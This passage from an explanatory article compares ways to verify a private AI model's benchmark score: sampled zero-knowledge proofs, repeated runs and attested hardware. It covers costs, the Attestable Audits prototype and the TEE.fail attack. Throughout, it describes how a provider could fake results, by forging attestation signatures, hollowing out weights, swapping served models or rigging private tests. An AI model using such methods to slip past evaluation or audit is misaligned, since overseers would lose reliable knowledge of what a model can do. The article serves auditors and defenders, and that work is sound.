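As in an ordinary spot check, the company can commit to all 1,000 answers and then prove only 44 chosen at random. For the 7-billion-weight model, these proofs cost about $28. The checker never needs the weights, which removes the biggest obstacle to spot checks of private models. The company must run the whole test with the rounded, whole-number version of the model that the proof software uses, because the original might answer some questions differently.

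South and colleagues suggest that a service reply to customers immediately and generate a proof only when somebody challenges an answer. They leave open whether the challenger, the provider or the loser should pay for the proof. Making the loser pay seems best for deterring false claims, since an honest provider would then recover its costs and customers would have a reason not to challenge every answer.

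### What a valid proof leaves open

A valid proof shows that some set of weights gives the stated outputs. Like a spot check, it can't show whether the company trained the model on the test questions or tested many versions and picked the one that scored best by luck.

A company may also rig the test itself. A checker can compare public questions with the official version, but a company that keeps its questions secret can prove a score of 95% on questions it wrote to be easy. South and colleagues acknowledge that a score on a private test means little by itself, though a regulator or another trusted body could write the test and publish its hash.

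Even a valid proof can leave the effective size of the model uncertain. Xia and colleagues cite an attack in which a provider keeps the design and number of weights of a large model but chooses weights that make most of the computation pointless. The result is equivalent to a much smaller model, yet its proofs are still valid. A checker can defeat this attack for an openly published model by comparing the hash in the proof with the hash of the published weights, but a private model has no published weights to compare against.

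A company could also prove its score with one model and serve customers another. To detect this, a customer needs a proof for an answer it received, so it can check that the hash matches the one in the proof of the score. Each proof covers only one answer. Catching a provider that substitutes a cheaper model 5% of the time would take proofs for 90 random answers, which would cost about $57.

Mistakes in the software can undermine all this, even when the mathematics is sound. While testing changes to a public version of zkLLM, Xia and colleagues found that it didn't tie the values of the weights to the proof, so they could change the weights and the proof still passed. A checker therefore needs an expert to review the program before relying on it.

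### How attestation works

A processor with attested hardware has a protected area, known as a trusted execution environment, which the machine's owner and its operating system are not supposed to be able to read or change. An attested evaluation works like this:

1. The manufacturer gives each processor a secret signing key and a certificate that others can use to recognise its signatures.
2. The checker reviews the evaluation code and records its hash.
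3. The claimant loads the code into the protected area, and the processor hashes it. This hash is the measurement.
4. The checker sends a nonce.
5. The code runs the model on the test and calculates the score.
6. The processor signs the measurement, the nonce, the score and the hashes of the model and the test.
7. The checker traces the signature to the manufacturer, compares the measurement with the hash from step 2, and confirms that the nonce is the one it sent.

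If the claimant changes the grader to add ten points, the measurement no longer matches. The checker can detect old results from the nonce and edited scores from the signature. The checker's computation takes a fraction of a second, but reviewing the code in step 2 can take days.

The protected area can also keep each side's data secret from the other. Before receiving any data, the code inside generates a key pair, and the processor signs the public key. The developer and the auditor use that key to encrypt the weights and the questions, respectively, so only the reviewed code can read them. This prevents the auditor from copying the model and the developer from training on the questions beforehand. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a way for outside auditors to run sophisticated evaluations without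 direct access to the weights.

Attestation has some of the same gaps as a proof. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, stresses that attestation can show which model and instructions processed an input, but not that the model's judgement was fair or correct. Attestation also doesn't cover what happened to the data before it reached the protected area. If someone removes the 100 hardest questions first, the processor will sign an accurate score for the remaining 900. The checker can detect this only by comparing the test's hash with the official one.

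### The Attestable Audits prototype

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built a working version of this procedure on Amazon's cloud for *Attestable Audits* (2025), a project unrelated to the similarly named start-up. They tested Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering general knowledge, summarising articles and responding to toxic messages. Their design publishes each signed result in a public log. Customers can later receive a signed statement with every answer that links the answer to the prompt, the audited model and the model's score. Customers can then confirm that the deployed model is the one that was tested, provided that the service also runs on attested hardware.

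The protected area had no GPU, so the researchers had to run the model on ordinary processors and compress its weights to 4 bits.

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | General knowledge score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected area, 4-bit model | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| Same number of processor cores, unprotected, 4-bit model | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| GPU, unprotected, 16-bit model | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

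By the prices in the paper's table, the protected version cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The figure of 21.7 times in the introduction is for the unprotected processors. A test with 1,000 answers of 500 tokens each would take 75 hours and cost $29 on the protected version, compared with 41 minutes and about 60 cents on the GPU. Most of the difference comes from not using a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect that a GPU with its own protected mode could reduce the overhead to about five times, but they didn't test one.

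The compressed model also scored 7.5 percentage points lower than the full one. Part of that gap may be chance, since the three set-ups that used the compressed model scored between 48.6% and 52.6%. The prototype can attest that one model is a compressed version of the other, but not that the two behave alike. A developer could pass a safety audit with the compressed model even if the full model, being more capable, gave dangerous help that the compressed one couldn't.

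According to Schnabl and colleagues, protected GPUs also couldn't work together at the time, which ruled out models too large for one card. Nvidia now says its attestation services cover anything from a single GPU to a global fleet. But Alpay and Alpay point out that customers still can't get manufacturer attestation for many rented GPUs, especially consumer cards.

Later projects have applied the idea more widely. Bicakci proposes it for public agencies that use AI to help assess grant applications. The agency would give an auditor a signed record containing hashes of the original application and the cleaned-up text the model read, along with the model's version, scoring rules and output. An applicant could then appeal without learning the scoring rules. Bicakci also cites a Microsoft service that runs language models in protected machines and lets customers verify which versions of the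 model and its instructions are approved.

Xia and colleagues describe a fine-tuning system that combines attestation with spot checks. The provider commits to intermediate results during training, and attested hardware later repeats randomly chosen parts of it. The system slowed training by only 11% to 36%, because the protected processor did a small share of the work. For a model with 14 billion weights, the provider had to store between 179 and 304 gigabytes for every 2,048 training examples.

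### The price of a forged signature

A checker can't distinguish a genuine attestation from a false one signed with the same key. Forgers therefore need to spend only what it takes to obtain a valid signing key, by bribing someone at the manufacturer, finding a flaw in the software or extracting the key from a processor, regardless of what the evaluation would cost. Someone who spends $10,000 on a key and signs 100 false reports has paid $100 for each.

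In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, which showed that someone with physical access to a server could forge attestations for recent Intel and AMD processors. SecurityWeek reports that the attacker could also forge attestations for Nvidia GPUs that rely on them. The equipment costs less than $1,000, according to CyberInsider.

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the research doesn't change the company's position that its products aren't meant to resist physical attacks of this type. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for not planning a fix. Nvidia does not appear to have published a reply, although Wombatech (2025) quotes Nvidia's earlier claim of protection against "anyone with physical access to the servers".

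The Hacker News (2025) found no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside the laboratory, and reported that the researchers recommend software defences but expect them to be expensive. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, says that Intel can't repair the weakness by updating the processor's built-in code. No later fix appears to exist for either company's affected processors. AMD does sometimes repair flaws it considers out of scope. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, for example, lists December 2025 updates for another flaw that requires physical access.

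The manufacturers' position may be acceptable to cloud customers who worry about a rogue employee, since the cloud company can guard the building. But when an AI developer attests to its own scores on its own servers, the party with physical access is the one with a reason to cheat. Equipment costing $1,000 and several weeks' pay for an expert are a minor expense if a false score is worth $50,000.

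Moving the server to the checker's building would protect the score but endanger the weights, since the checker could then attack the protected area. A data centre with no stake in the result is a better place, although one owned by a cloud company that has invested in the developer wouldn't qualify. O'Gara and colleagues call for stronger protection against tampering, up to the level needed to resist governments, but list this as needing more research.

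Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on processors from several manufacturers, so that each checker can choose which manufacturers to trust. If a checker requires all the signed results to agree, anyone faking a result would need to obtain several signing keys. But the developer would have to load its weights onto every machine, and compromising any one of them could leak the model.

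If every attestation identifies the processor and goes into a public log, a checker can also look for misuse of stolen keys. For example, if one key signs 40 evaluations in an hour and each takes an hour to run, someone has probably extracted the key from its processor. The manufacturer can then revoke the key's certificate. This check would miss a careful cheat who signs only one false report a month.

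Attestation also depends on the manufacturer's design, which outsiders may struggle to inspect. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security analysis of Nvidia's protected mode, finds that some components are built into the GPU or available only as compiled programs. Nvidia also kept the system compatible with older software, so data travels between the processor and the GPU by several routes, each with its own format, which makes the protection harder to assess.

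### Choosing between the three checks

If the model is public, the checker should repeat a sample of the test, which costs very little for a small model. For a private model, attestation on a neutral party's machine is cheaper than proofs and better suited to long answers and large tests. Sampled proofs are worth the extra cost when the claimant controls the hardware and has enough at stake to attack it. Proofs are not yet an option for a long agent task on a frontier model, so the checker has to use attestation or a supervised rerun.

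The table compares the three for the 1,000-question multiple-choice test, with a 7-billion-weight model and the 2026 proving times that Xia and colleagues measured.

| | Repeating the work | Zero-knowledge proof | Attested hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimant's cost | About 10 cents for the original run, plus giving a checker access to the weights | About $640 for all answers, or $28 for 44 chosen at random | About 48 times the GPU cost in the 2025 prototype, and an estimated five times on protected GPUs |
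| Checker's cost | Under a cent for 44 answers, or 10 cents for all of them, plus a suitable GPU | Usually seconds per proof, plus a review of the proof software | A fraction of a second, plus a review of the evaluation code |
| Trust required | The claimant must trust the checker with the weights, and readers must trust the checker's verdict | The cryptography and the software that implements it | The manufacturer, its design and whoever controls the machine |
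| Cheapest remaining fake | A model trained on the test questions | A model trained on the test questions, which may also be much smaller than it appears | A forged signature, for under $1,000 of equipment if the claimant holds an affected machine; otherwise a model trained on the questions, if they have leaked |
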